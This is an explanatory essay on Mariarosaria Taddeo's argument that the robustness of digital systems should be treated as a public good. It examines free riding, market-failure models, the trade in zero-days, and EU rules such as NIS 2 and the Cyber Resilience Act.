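# Mariarosaria Taddeo on whether cybersecurity is a public good

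## What does it mean to call cybersecurity a public good?

People and companies mostly buy cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against attack and failure, for themselves. In *Is cybersecurity a public good?* (2019), a six-page article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Mariarosaria Taddeo asks whether societies should treat it as a public good, as economists do street lighting. She argues that they should do so for the robustness of digital systems, meaning roughly how reliably they behave when something goes wrong, but not for the detection of threats or responses to attacks. Taddeo is a philosopher at the University of Oxford and has edited *Minds and Machines* since 2016, according to her Oxford Internet Institute staff page, *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, so she was the journal's editor when the article appeared. Oxford's publication record lists the article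 as peer reviewed.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if the supplier has a practical way to keep people who do not pay from benefiting. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods, shown here with examples from security.

| Kind of good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Example |
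|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A day of a consultant's time after a break-in |
| Club good | No | Yes | A subscription service that warns of new malicious software |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | The hours that volunteers can spare for bug reports on a free program |
| Public good | No | No | A published fix for a free program, which anyone can download |

"Public good" is an economic term and doesn't imply praise. Food, for example, matters more than street lighting but is a private good. The term also doesn't mean that the state supplies the good. Taddeo accepts the economic concept but adds that a society may decide to treat something as a public good for moral or political reasons. Her case for robustness depends on that addition.

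Real cases fit these categories only loosely. In *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, Sharma (2023) classifies open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and reuse, as an impure public good that is non-excludable but "somewhat rivalrous". Copying the code leaves no less of it for others, but its maintainers have limited time.

Antivirus software is harder to classify. Brighi and Chiara (2021), in *La cybersecurity come bene pubblico*, follow the American lawyer Paul Rosenzweig in calling antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems private goods, on the grounds that the owner can limit who uses them and that one party's use affects others. The first ground is sound, but the second stretches the definition. A million people can run the same antivirus program without leaving less of it for the next customer, so it is excludable but not rivalrous, which makes it a club good. Brighi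 and Chiara seem to be thinking of side effects, such as a firewall that may simply send attackers on to someone with weaker defences. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, and goods of all four kinds can have them. A dose of vaccine is a private good, because only one person can use it and others can be denied it, yet it also protects people who never had the injection. The low level of disease in a vaccinated town is a public good. Much of the disagreement about cybersecurity comes from failing to distinguish individual security products from the shared security they help produce, which corresponds to the town's low level of disease.

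### Free riding

A supplier that cannot exclude people who don't pay may struggle to find anyone who will. In an invented example, ten firms build their products on the same open-source library, a package of ready-made code. An audit of the library would cost £50,000 and save each firm £12,000 by finding flaws before attackers do. The total benefit is £120,000, which is £70,000 more than the audit costs. But a firm that pays for the audit alone ends up £38,000 worse off, while the other nine download the corrected library and gain £12,000 each. No single firm will pay, because each would rather free ride, which means benefiting from the good while others pay for it.

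If all ten firms split the bill, the audit costs each firm 5 and leaves it 7 ahead. Five firms could also pay for it, at 10 each, and come out 2 ahead. With only four, each would owe 12.5, which is more than its benefit. But every firm would rather get its 12 without paying, so each has a reason to wait for the others, and the audit may never happen. In general, with *n* firms, a benefit *b* to each and a cost *c*, the problem arises when *b* < *c* < *nb*, meaning that the good is worth more than its cost to the group as a whole but less than its cost to any single firm. This is a market failure, a case in which buying and selling leaves a good under- or over-supplied compared with what would benefit everyone most.

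If the auditor could exclude firms that did not pay from using the corrected library, all ten would buy it at any price below 12, and the audit would be paid for. The library would then be a club good, and a small firm or charity that could not afford it would keep running the flawed version.

Something close to this happened with Log4Shell, a flaw in log4j, a free logging package that many applications relied on. According to Brookings' *Strengthening digital infrastructure*, the flaw entered the code in 2013, came to light only in 2021 and exposed tens of millions of devices. Lawfare's *Open-Source Security* describes the software vendors who profit from such code as free riders with little incentive to contribute to it or secure it. The invented example is too bleak in giving every firm the same 12 whether or not it contributes. Brookings reports that companies which contribute to open-source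 software get up to 100% more productive value from it than their free-riding peers. Some firms therefore have a selfish reason to contribute, but the log4j flaw still took eight years to come to light.

The number of firms in the example, *n*, can be far larger than ten. Athey, Gandal and Moore (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, point out that whole sectors of the world economy depend on the same few products and services, and that attackers have strong incentives to target them. They judge that growing exposure to system-wide failures has more than cancelled out the improvement in individual defences. As *n* grows, so does the gap between what an audit is worth to everyone and what it is worth to any one firm.

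The economist Hal Varian had applied this reasoning to computing by 2004. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which summarises his paper, a system's reliability often depends on the effort of many people, which makes reliability a public good and tempts each of them to shirk. Varian's "reliability" is close to what Taddeo calls robustness.

### Robustness, resilience and response

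An audit of shared code is one small part of cybersecurity, and much of the rest is very different. Taddeo divides the field into three domains.

A system is robust to the extent that it behaves as expected even when it receives faulty inputs or makes errors in execution. If a home security camera receives a garbled message over the internet, for example, a robust camera discards the message and keeps filming, while a fragile one might crash or let the sender take control. Most of the work of making a system robust is expensive, including careful design, code checking, testing, and deliberate probing for weaknesses.

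Taddeo uses "resilience" to mean the ability to withstand attacks by detecting threats and anomalies. Engineers commonly use the word for a system's ability to keep running or recover after damage, and EU law also uses it more broadly than she does. Detection requires monitoring files, emails, devices or network traffic, and sometimes the people using them. For example, a bank's website is resilient in Taddeo's sense when it flags a session because the customer's mouse is moving in an unfamiliar way.

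Response is what a system or its owner does against an attack. It ranges from mild measures, such as an email program isolating an infected attachment before anyone opens it, to hacking back, where the victim, often a private company, attacks the attacker's systems in return.

Taddeo does not separate the domains sharply. She uses the phrase "withstand attacks" for both robust and resilient systems, so the difference seems to be whether a measure depends on monitoring for problems. Antivirus software belongs to two domains, since it scans for malicious software and then disables what it finds. Disaster recovery is on her list of cybersecurity practices but has no obvious place in the scheme. Brighi and Chiara, who divide security measures into prevention, monitoring and restoration, classify it as restoration. This vagueness is tolerable in a philosophical argument, but a government that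 wanted to fund or regulate only one domain would need clearer boundaries.

### The public-health doctrine

Taddeo was answering what she calls a "mounting consensus" that cybersecurity as a whole is a public good. The most developed statement of that view comes from Deirdre Mulligan, a scholar of law and technology then at Berkeley, and Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell. In *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011), they reviewed the doctrines that had guided policy until then (prevention, risk management and deterrence through accountability) and judged that none had proved effective. They proposed instead "public cybersecurity", which borrows its methods from public health.

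Five years later the two restated the doctrine with a colleague in *Public Cybersecurity and Rationalizing Information Sharing* (Schneider, Sedenberg and Mulligan, 2016). The doctrine has two goals, to produce security and to manage its absence, since perfect security is as unattainable as a population without illness. By the same analogy, prevention comes before recovery, and the authorities may restrict what a person or company does online, much as quarantine restricts movement, but only if the restriction benefits the collective. The doctrine excludes punishment purely for retribution. It also excludes compensation for victims, because compensation makes economic sense only if attacks are rare.

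One objection to the analogy with disease is that hackers, unlike viruses, act with intent. Schneider and colleagues reply that pathogens also adapt to defences, and that preventive measures work whatever the motive behind the harm: a condom protects against someone who is knowingly spreading HIV, and a patch closes a hole to every attacker who would have used it. This is persuasive for prevention but less so for detection, where an attacker can study the detector and change tactics to evade it. They are cautious about the analogy themselves, and want policymakers to assess each measure borrowed from medicine before adopting it. The International Risk Governance Center, which commissioned the piece, was more doubtful. In the preface, it considers whether calling cybersecurity a public good would make the trade-offs with privacy and innovation easier to resolve, but says it is "not convinced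 this is true".

They argue that cybersecurity meets the economist's definition of a public good. It is non-rivalrous because one user's benefit from the security of a networked system does not reduce another's, and non-excludable because nobody can easily exclude the users of a secure system from the benefits of its security. The argument for non-excludability holds for people who are already users, but price can stop others from becoming users. A household that can afford only a cheap camera gets only the security that camera provides. This is why Taddeo classes robustness, as the market now supplies it, as a club good.

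Both sides can be right, because they are describing different goods. The doctrine is about the general health of a network, which benefits everyone connected to it, including strangers whom a hijacked machine might otherwise attack. Taddeo is writing about a property of particular systems, which have a price.

Her main complaint, though, is about the word "cybersecurity". It covers risk assessment, cryptography, surveillance, physical security, hacking back and more, and she finds it "conceptually unwarranted" to call all of it a public good without distinguishing between practices, scopes and actors. The label supports a claim on public money and sometimes a case for compulsion. Steven Weber, a political scientist whom she counts as part of the consensus, saw this too. Brighi and Chiara report his argument that a society that treats most or all of cybersecurity as a public good may have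 to accept more coercion than it is used to. The public-health model also includes monitoring from the start. Schneider and colleagues note that disease surveillance goes ahead without patients' explicit consent, provided the authorities collect only the information they need and keep it confidential. Taddeo applies the label only to robustness because she thinks extending it further would make surveillance and counter-attack harder to question.

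Rosenzweig, again in Brighi and Chiara's account, also rejects the blanket label. He holds that cybersecurity is a public good only where it consists of sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats. Information about vulnerabilities helps builders make systems robust, so he and Taddeo overlap there. Information about threats mostly serves detection, which Taddeo does not call a public good. The two apply different tests. A published warning passes the economic test because it costs nothing to pass on and is hard to keep from anyone. Taddeo asks whether the public interest justifies treating a whole domain as a public good.

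The unrestricted view had plenty of support and still does. The World Economic Forum's 2018 press release *Cybersecurity Threats Outpacing Abilities of Governments and Companies* included a call to "recognize cybersecurity as a public good" while Taddeo was finishing a two-year term on the Forum's cybersecurity council. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) still make the public-health case for the field as a whole, on the evidence that people invest too little in security because they cannot fully capture the benefits they pay for. This argument from externalities gives governments a reason to act, but it does not show that every security product is non-rivalrous and non-excludable.

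Taddeo also signed a World Economic Forum article, *We must treat cybersecurity as a public good. Here's why*, whose headline does not limit the claim to robustness. The Forum lists the article under Francesca Bosco, evidently her co-author. Bosco has made the unrestricted claim on her own, writing for CyberCercle that cybersecurity, like global peace, must be treated as a public good. The headline is weak evidence that Taddeo contradicts herself, because editors often write headlines and her journal article also begins by explicitly agreeing with the consensus before narrowing the claim to robustness.

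## Why does Taddeo want robust systems treated as a public good?

Taddeo begins her case for singling out robustness by noting that cyberattacks keep growing in number and impact, even though companies and governments put more and more effort into cybersecurity. She cites a survey in which 90% of companies supporting critical infrastructure had suffered at least one attack between 2017 and 2019 that exposed data or seriously disrupted their work. She blames this partly on the brittleness of digital systems, which favours attackers over defenders, and partly on how societies govern security. Her argument for governing robustness differently has six steps.

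1. Making a system robust is expensive.
2. The market therefore supplies robustness as a club good, and people who can't pay go without.
3. Producers compete on price, so some of them sacrifice robustness to keep their devices cheap, and fragile devices spread around the world.
4. Information societies need robust systems, because critical infrastructure and people's daily routines depend on them.
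5. Cost should therefore not decide who gets systems that are robust enough for their purpose.
6. Societies should therefore treat robustness as a public good and share its costs fairly.

Even if robust systems are treated as a public good, users may have to pay something. What counts as "robust enough" also depends on the device and its setting, so an insulin pump would have to meet a higher standard than a light bulb.

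Step 2 is slightly wrong. Robustness is excludable because it comes inside a product that a shop can refuse to hand over, not because it is expensive. A lighthouse is expensive too, but it guides ships whose owners never paid for it. Robustness is also only partly non-rivalrous. A million routers can run the same well-tested code, but two households can't both take home the same router. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* draws a similar distinction between the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, and particular steam engines, which are private goods.

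For step 3, Taddeo's example is the Internet of Things, meaning cameras, thermostats and other everyday objects that connect to the internet. She cites Symantec's average of 5,200 attacks a month on such devices in 2018, which she calls almost double the 3,650 of 2016. The rise is about 42%, and counting attacks is a poor way to measure how well manufacturers build the devices, especially while the number of devices is growing. McFadden, Wood and colleagues (2019) offer better evidence in *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, a study for the Internet Society. They cite an analysis of ten common types of consumer device that found serious vulnerabilities in 70% of them. They also give a cause that Taddeo leaves out. Buyers often can't tell a secure device from an insecure one, so a manufacturer that pays for security gets little reward for it. Making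 robust devices cheaper would not solve this, because buyers still wouldn't know which devices were robust.

Taddeo expects side benefits from treating robust systems as a public good. Governments would pay more attention to how a weakness in one device endangers others, and companies in the same supply chain would have more reason to tell each other about vulnerabilities. Faster patching might then shrink the trade in undisclosed flaws and slow the cyber arms race. These effects are plausible, but she offers no data to support them.

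### Traffic lights, street lights and routers

Steps 1 to 3 describe a market but don't establish that a society must do anything about it. Taddeo acknowledges that robustness is "not per se a public good" but writes that societies should treat it as one because they depend on it. Her model is the traffic light, which she thinks societies treat as a public good because it makes roads so much safer.

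Traffic lights are an odd example of a society deciding to make an excludable good public, because a traffic light on an open road is already close to being a public good. Every driver at the junction can see it without using it up. The example does fit robustness in another way, since traffic lights work only if nearly everyone obeys them, and some of the value of robust devices appears only when nearly everyone has one.

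Taddeo also compares robustness to street lights and national defence, which all citizens pay for through taxes and all enjoy. A resident who installs a street light can't stop the neighbours from using it, and an army can't defend a city while leaving out one flat. Such things are very hard to sell to individuals, which is the usual reason for funding them through taxes. But a company that makes routers can withhold a router until the customer pays, and it can refuse security updates to customers whose subscriptions have lapsed. Robust routers, unlike street lights, would therefore be non-excludable only if a government or some other body guaranteed access to them.

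A robust router is more like a public good in what it does for strangers than in what it does for its owner. Attackers hijack insecure devices by the thousand and combine them into botnets, which they use to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it goes down. A router that resists hijacking protects the people whom the botnet would have attacked. Although the owner's benefit is excludable, the manufacturer can't withhold this protection from people who didn't contribute.

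### Publicised goods

One objection to step 6 comes from political philosophy. Baltzly (2020), in *concerning publicized goods (or, the promiscuity of the public goods argument)*, calls a good "publicized" if it is public only because a policy makes it available to everyone. He creates examples by putting the words "guaranteed universal access to" in front of a private good, such as WiFi. Many familiar public goods are of this kind, since people could be excluded from them even though nobody is. A city could fence its parks and charge for entry, and a state could restrict unemployment payments to people who had paid premiums.

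Baltzly does not discuss cybersecurity, but guaranteed access to robust devices is clearly a publicised good. If a government can turn any excludable good into a public one by deciding to, then the fact that the good is public can't justify that decision. Otherwise, the same reasoning would justify free furniture or free films. Economists usually answer that the state should provide only public goods whose benefits exceed their costs. Baltzly replies that once publicised goods count, officials would have to apply that test to everything for sale and everything someone might invent. He concludes that being public only makes a good eligible for state provision.

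Taddeo can reply that she thinks the state should make robustness a public good because societies depend on it. Her reasoning would be circular only if she argued that the state should guarantee robustness because it is already a public good. The public interest in steps 4 and 5 justifies the arrangement she recommends, and "public good" is only her name for it. Similarly, according to the P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods*, goods often become public or private through deliberate policy choices. Kallhoff (2022), in *Why Societies Need Public Goods*, also defends public goods for what they do for a society, such as including people and strengthening a shared sense of citizenship.

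The reply answers the charge of circularity, but the argument then rests entirely on the public-interest premise, and plenty of essential things stay private. Baltzly points out that furniture is part of any minimum standard of living, yet states don't usually provide it. Instead, they give poor people money and let them choose their own tables. Taddeo doesn't explain why a government shouldn't do the same with routers.

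There are at least two reasons, neither of which applies to a table. A household with more money may still buy a fragile router because it can't see the difference, and much of the benefit of a robust one goes to strangers, whom the household has little reason to consider. Both reasons make robustness resemble vaccination, where, as Baltzly notes, the aim is often universal consumption rather than universal access. Universal access would let everyone have a robust router, while universal consumption would mean that nobody had a fragile one. Access alone wouldn't protect the strangers, because a botnet can use any fragile router that somebody chooses to buy. Taddeo writes mostly about access, but she also wants the public sector to ensure that devices on the market are robust enough, which comes close to universal consumption.

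### When does the market fail?

Suppose that a secure router costs £30 more than a fragile one, but saves its buyer £10 in expected losses and saves outsiders £40 in total. Society would get £50 of benefit for £30, but the buyer would lose £20 and so wouldn't choose it. In principle, the outsiders could pay the buyer £25 to choose the secure router, which would leave the buyer £5 better off and the outsiders £15 better off. But they are thousands of strangers who don't know whose router would have been used to attack them, and each would rather let the others pay. More generally, the market fails when *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*, where *b* is the buyer's benefit, *e* is the outsiders' benefit and *c* is the extra cost.

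Many writers, including Dykstra and Yurcik, infer from the existence of outside benefits that markets supply too little security. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, calls this inference "a colossal error". In the router example, suppose that the buyer gains £35 and outsiders gain £15. The total is still £50 and the cost still £30, but now the buyer comes out £5 ahead and buys the router anyway. Outsiders get their £15 benefit without paying. There is an externality but no market failure, because there is no missed trade that would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. Economists call such an externality inframarginal, meaning that it doesn't affect the choice being made.

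Security comes in more than two grades, though. An extra feature might cost £5 and be worth £2 to the buyer and £8 to outsiders. The buyer who willingly paid £30 for the secure router will decline the feature, and the market does fail in that case. Dourado allows for such cases, but argues that a small remaining externality justifies at most a small intervention.

He thinks most owners of critical infrastructure are like the buyer who gains £35, since a serious attack would cost them enormous sums. He cites surveys in which executives said they valued security highly, and an estimate from 2000 that firms were investing too much in it. He adds that people who complain of underinvestment name few specific precautions that firms are neglecting. He makes an exception for regulated utilities, whose incentives depend on the rules governing their returns. He claims only that the evidence of market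 failure is weak. His own evidence isn't strong either, because an executive can value security highly and still ignore other people's losses.

Dourado's request for specific neglected precautions is fair, and it can be answered for consumer devices. McFadden and colleagues list easily guessed passwords, data sent unencrypted and insecure ways of updating software. They also note that the company behind a smart lock typically bears none of the cost when a burglar opens the lock. His critique therefore weakens Taddeo's case for banks more than her case for cheap cameras, which she uses as her example.

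Even the £35 router may not sell if buyers can't tell that it is secure. A shopper who thinks there is a 50% chance that a router advertised as secure really is secure will value it at only £17.50 more than the fragile one, so won't pay £30 more for it. This problem doesn't depend on effects on outsiders, so it would remain even if Dourado were entirely right about externalities.

### What models of free riding predict

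So far the buyer's benefit has been a fixed sum, but in a network it depends on how many other people have protection. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, modelled a large network in which infections spread between neighbours and each computer owner decides whether to pay for protection. The outcome depends on whether the protection is strong, which makes a computer immune, or weak, which reduces the risk of a direct attack but not the risk of infection from a neighbour.

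In Lelarge and Bolot's example, each computer has ten neighbours on average, a 1% chance of direct infection and a 50% chance of catching an infection from any infected neighbour. Suppose also that an infection costs £1,000 and that even weak protection stops every direct attack. If nobody has protection, almost everyone gets infected, and strong protection is worth about £993. If everyone else has strong protection, an unprotected computer's risk is only 1%, and protecting it is worth £10. Each owner who buys protection therefore reduces the next owner's incentive to buy it, which is free riding. At a price of £100, about 81% of owners in the model buy strong protection, but the network's total costs would be lowest if about 86% did. The shortfall costs about £10 per owner.

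With weak protection, by contrast, each owner who invests makes investing more attractive to the next, because an owner gains little from protection while the neighbours are infected. On the same figures, everyone buys it if the price is below about 7 pence, and nobody does if the price is above £10. Between those prices, either everyone buys or nobody does, and persuading enough owners to buy first can lead the rest to follow. At £100 nobody buys, and owners lose about £993 each on average, when universal protection would have cost them £100 each. In this example, the all-or-nothing trap costs owners far more than free riding does.

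Lelarge and Bolot also found that improving a security technology can reduce the number of people who use it at a given price. Many owners have to use a poor technology for it to achieve anything, but as it improves, some drop out and rely on the rest. This matters for Taddeo because a truly robust device, which should behave properly whatever its neighbours send it, is closer to strong protection. If the model is right, better engineering alone won't make all devices robust. But under the same model, many people will buy robust devices voluntarily if they can recognise them and the price is moderate, which is less bleak than her step 3.

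In most other models, too, selfish players invest too little in security. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) reaches that result for large networks, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves an underinvestment theorem for AI agents in finance. But these models all assume that one player's security helps the others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) assumes instead that attackers move on to other targets, and concludes that organisations spend too much on their private defences. The same could be true of routers. If a botnet's operator can hijack the next fragile router instead, securing one router saves outsiders much less than £40, and the large benefits come only once fragile routers are scarce. That is a reason to prefer a minimum standard for all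 routers over persuading buyers one at a time.

Taddeo describes producers who underinvest in security so that they can charge less, but price competition can also lead firms to underinvest so that they can keep prices higher. Comino, Fedele and Manenti (2025), in *Cyber(in)security and Interoperability in Digital Services*, modelled two platforms that compete for users while hackers attack them. The platforms invest less than the social optimum at every level of interoperability, meaning the degree to which their services work together. One cause is that when the services are connected, each platform's security also protects its rival's users. The other is that if one platform becomes more secure, its rival cuts prices to keep up, so both hold back on security to avoid a price war.

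The strategic cause alone is enough to make platforms underinvest in security. With the values from one of the simulations, Comino and colleagues' formulas give unconnected platforms a security level of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, against a social optimum of 0.58. No security spills over between these platforms, so free riding can't explain the shortfall. The result also depends on how the platforms make money. When they earn their revenue from advertising and can't compete on price, security is their only means of attracting users, and they may invest too much in it.

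In *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, Arce (2026) is more hopeful about the market. In his model, a digital ecosystem such as a social network or an office suite gains market share by improving its security, and its rival responds by improving too. That incentive works only where users can notice the difference, and people who buy cheap cameras and routers rarely can.

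## Who should pay for robust systems, and who should build them?

If buyers can't recognise a robust router, someone has to check it for them. Taddeo gives this job to the state, which should set standards, certify and test products, oversee manufacturers and make sure people get redress when someone neglects a duty. Companies should design robust products, cooperate with the state's tests and share information about vulnerabilities. Users are responsible for "cyber hygiene", such as installing updates and not reusing passwords.

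Taddeo is less specific about who should pay. She says products need not be free, but the parties involved should share the costs equitably, with the public sector covering some of them, such as writing standards and testing technologies. She doesn't say who should pay for careful design, which accounts for much of the cost of robustness. Presumably manufacturers would pay for it first and recover the money through their prices. If so, her comparison with street lights, which taxpayers fund, fits only the standards and tests.

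Taddeo claims three advantages for this arrangement. Two of them, a systemic approach and easier collaboration, are the side benefits described earlier. The other, shared responsibility, is more a description of the arrangement than an advantage of it. In her view, collaboration becomes easier because a manufacturer that is responsible for its product's robustness needs to know about flaws in the components it buys.

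Redress could improve incentives more than she suggests. Brighi and Chiara wrote in 2021 that when software failed to stop an intrusion, there was no mechanism for holding its maker liable, so end users bore the whole cost. In the earlier router example, a manufacturer that had to pay for the £40 of harm to outsiders would spend £30 to prevent it. But the victims of a botnet would first have to find out who made the routers used to attack them, so liability can't replace standards that apply before a product goes on sale.

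The users' share is the hardest to turn into law. Brighi and Chiara cite a poll at a workshop of NIST, the American standards agency, in which 82% of responses agreed that manufacturers and customers share responsibility for securing connected devices. They suggest that Italian consumer law might already provide a basis for this, since it denies compensation to people who knew a defect was dangerous and chose to expose themselves to it. But few owners of cheap cameras know about such defects, and they cannot install an update if the manufacturer never wrote one.

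### The trade in unknown flaws

Taddeo hopes that sharing information will shrink the market for zero-days, which are flaws that the maker of a product doesn't yet know about. Criminals and governments pay for them because no patch exists. Suppose a zero-day is worth £10,000 a week to whoever uses it, and each week there is a 10% chance that someone discovers and patches it. It will last ten weeks on average, so it is worth about £100,000. If companies warn each other and the weekly chance rises to 25%, it will last four weeks on average and be worth about £40,000. Fewer people will then bother to look for flaws to sell.

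This effect could be smaller than it looks. A buyer that needs access all year would have to replace its zero-day about 13 times instead of five, so it might buy more of them. Sharing reduces the number of sales only if the lower value of each flaw prevents more sales than the need for replacements adds. Taddeo doesn't discuss this, and says only that sharing "may" reduce the market.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about flaws and attacks. According to Brighi and Chiara, they fear damage to their reputation and liability for what happened. As with the audit of the shared library, one company bears the whole burden of disclosure, while everyone who learns from it benefits. Taddeo's demand for redress makes this worse, because a company that has to pay for its failures has more reason to hide them.

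Governments have their own motive for keeping flaws secret. Police and intelligence agencies use zero-days to install spying software on their targets' devices, and they can do so only while the flaw stays open for everyone else too. Brighi and Chiara think this explains why EU member states are reluctant to give up control over vulnerability reporting. Taddeo has the state oversee companies but names nobody to oversee the state, so under her scheme a government could certify a phone as robust while one of its agencies kept a flaw in that phone secret.

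### A test for European law

Brighi and Chiara used Taddeo's argument to test EU policy. They looked for a redistribution of responsibilities, cooperation between the public and private sectors, and the exchange of information. The European Commission's documents hardly mention robustness but constantly mention resilience. They argue that the EU's "resilience" includes Taddeo's "robustness", because it covers preventing incidents by finding and fixing a system's weak points.

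They found all three elements in the EU's cybersecurity strategy of December 2020. The Commission was considering a duty of care for manufacturers of connected devices, promoting security certificates for products and planning investment of up to €4.5 billion in the digital supply chain. It also proposed a network of centres for exchanging information about threats. Brighi and Chiara excluded the parts on cybercrime, deterrence and military cyber defence, which belong to Taddeo's other two domains.

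They reached a similar verdict on the Commission's proposal for NIS 2, a directive on the security of organisations that provide important services, such as energy and healthcare. The original NIS directive of 2016 had covered too few organisations and, as the Commission admitted, had failed to get governments and companies to share information systematically. Under the proposal, each country would appoint a trusted intermediary between people who discover vulnerabilities and the companies that have to fix them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would keep a register of vulnerabilities. Organisations would have to consider their suppliers' security practices. They could also exchange information within trusted groups, which was meant to ease companies' fear of disclosure.

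Brighi and Chiara conclude that the EU's approach supports the idea of robustness as a public good, but their test is too easy to pass. A law that promoted only network monitoring could pass it by redistributing responsibilities, bringing companies and governments together and making them exchange information. Some of the information that NIS 2 covers, such as signs that an attacker has broken in, mainly serves detection. The three elements of the test also leave out Taddeo's central demand, that cost should not decide who gets a robust system. NIS 2's rules on how power companies manage risk, for example, do little for a household choosing a router.

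### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes much closer to what Taddeo proposed. It covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, from baby monitors to operating systems, and despite its name it is largely about robustness in her sense. Its preamble identifies two problems. The first is that products have widespread vulnerabilities and get too few security updates, and the second is that users lack the information to choose secure ones. Taddeo's argument covers only the first.

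Most of the Act does not apply yet. The dates below come from *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre.

| Manufacturer's duty | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| Assess risks and design, develop and produce secure products | No, it starts in December 2027 |
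| Fix vulnerabilities during the product's support period | No, it starts in December 2027 |

Article 13, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, gives manufacturers a broad design duty. They must assess a product's security risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. Products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design rules, so fragile devices will remain in homes for years.

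The reporting duty already covers older products still on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, so the reporting rules don't set a deadline for the fix. These rules may still change, since the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying cyber reporting.

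A legal duty to report flaws overcomes companies' fear for their reputation better than an appeal to the public interest does. But this duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it doesn't apply to a zero-day that nobody has used or whose use the manufacturer hasn't noticed. The law may therefore shorten the time attackers can keep exploiting a zero-day, but it doesn't produce the earlier warnings between companies that Taddeo had in mind.

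Governments also disagreed with the Commission over who would receive the reports. Chiara (2026), in *Il governo della cybersicurezza*, recounts that the Commission wanted manufacturers to notify only ENISA, but member states insisted that national incident teams receive the reports too. They had a practical reason, since ENISA doesn't handle incidents itself, but in Chiara's view they also wanted control over information that matters for national security. The national team that receives a report normally passes it on without delay to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but in exceptional circumstances it may hold the report back on cybersecurity grounds. Until it shares the report, the other teams can't warn users in their own countries.

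### Do minimum standards make robustness non-excludable?

From December 2027, shops in the EU will no longer be able to offer cheaper new routers that don't meet the standard. Buyers won't have to tell which models meet it, and other people will gain some protection from botnets. Among people who buy new routers, this is close to what Baltzly calls universal consumption. Minimum standards therefore stop manufacturers from selling robustness as an optional extra, but they don't make it non-excludable, because shops can still turn away anyone who can't afford a router.

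They may also raise prices. Suppose a fragile router cost £40 and a robust one costs £70. A household with £50 could have bought the fragile one, but now keeps its old router, which may be worse. A £20 voucher would let it buy the robust router, and taxpayers would get something for their money, since that router saves outsiders £40. A voucher is also closer to Taddeo's idea of sharing costs than a standard that leaves manufacturers and their customers to pay for everything.

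The price rise depends heavily on how many devices a company sells. If checking a router's software costs £3 million, that adds £3 to the price of each router for a company that sells a million, but £300 for a company that sells 10,000. Strict standards can therefore drive small manufacturers out of the market. Dourado warns that naive regulation may do more harm than the market failure it is meant to correct, as a standard would if it required £50 of extra security for £20 of benefit.

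Robustness can also become excludable again as a product ages. NCSC Ireland writes that manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under Commission guidance from July 2026, this duty ends with the support period, while the duty to report continues. A manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting an old camera, but not have to fix it. Households that can't afford to replace the camera will go without protection.

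Under the Act, volunteers who publish free software without making money from it don't have a manufacturer's duties, and foundations that support free software for others' commercial use face only light rules. A company that builds the code into a product it sells is responsible for the security of that product. This could change the outcome in the earlier example of ten firms that share a library, where each firm gained only £12,000 from a £50,000 audit, so none would pay for it alone. If a firm also stood to lose £100,000 in European sales by selling an insecure product, it would pay for the audit even if the other nine benefited without contributing.

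### Private networks and public coercion

Standards for products are attractive partly because states have little direct control over the internet. Chiara cites research finding that about 16 corporate groups, based in seven countries, form the centre of the global network. He also cites a December 2020 count in which private companies owned and ran 279 of 475 undersea cables. Governments can't protect these networks the way they protect a border, so they mostly impose duties on the companies that own them.

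Punishing attackers instead is difficult because they hide behind other people's hijacked devices and often operate from countries that tolerate them. Chiara concludes that effective regulation tends to apply before an incident, when the attacker's identity doesn't matter. This supports Taddeo's emphasis on robustness, although Chiara's argument concerns the power of states, not public goods. A manufacturer in another country may ignore an EU arrest warrant for a hacker, but it must meet EU standards to sell routers in the EU.

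National governments can make this system more expensive by adding their own rules. Italy created a security regime for organisations that matter to national security while the EU was already revising NIS, and Chiara finds that most of its duties overlapped with the European ones. He warns of a "mosaic of compliance" that could leave everyone less secure. The Cyber Resilience Act prevents some of this duplication for products, because member states can't add cybersecurity requirements before a compliant product goes on sale. They can still set stricter requirements for the products they buy themselves, so a government that wants better routers can use its own purchases to create a market for them.

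All these duties are coercive, so Steven Weber's 2017 warning about the coercion that public-health models imply applies to them. According to Brighi and Chiara, a society that wants more of an undersupplied public good can persuade people, monitor what happens or intervene in private choices, and the warning is mainly about intervention.

Taddeo's narrower proposal needs less of this. A ban on selling fragile routers restricts manufacturers and removes one choice from buyers, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect what people do online. Her demand for cyber hygiene could bring the problem back. If too few people install updates voluntarily, a government might require automatic updates or let internet providers disconnect infected devices. She doesn't say how far a state may go to make users practice cyber hygiene.

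### What happens when AI makes robustness cheaper?

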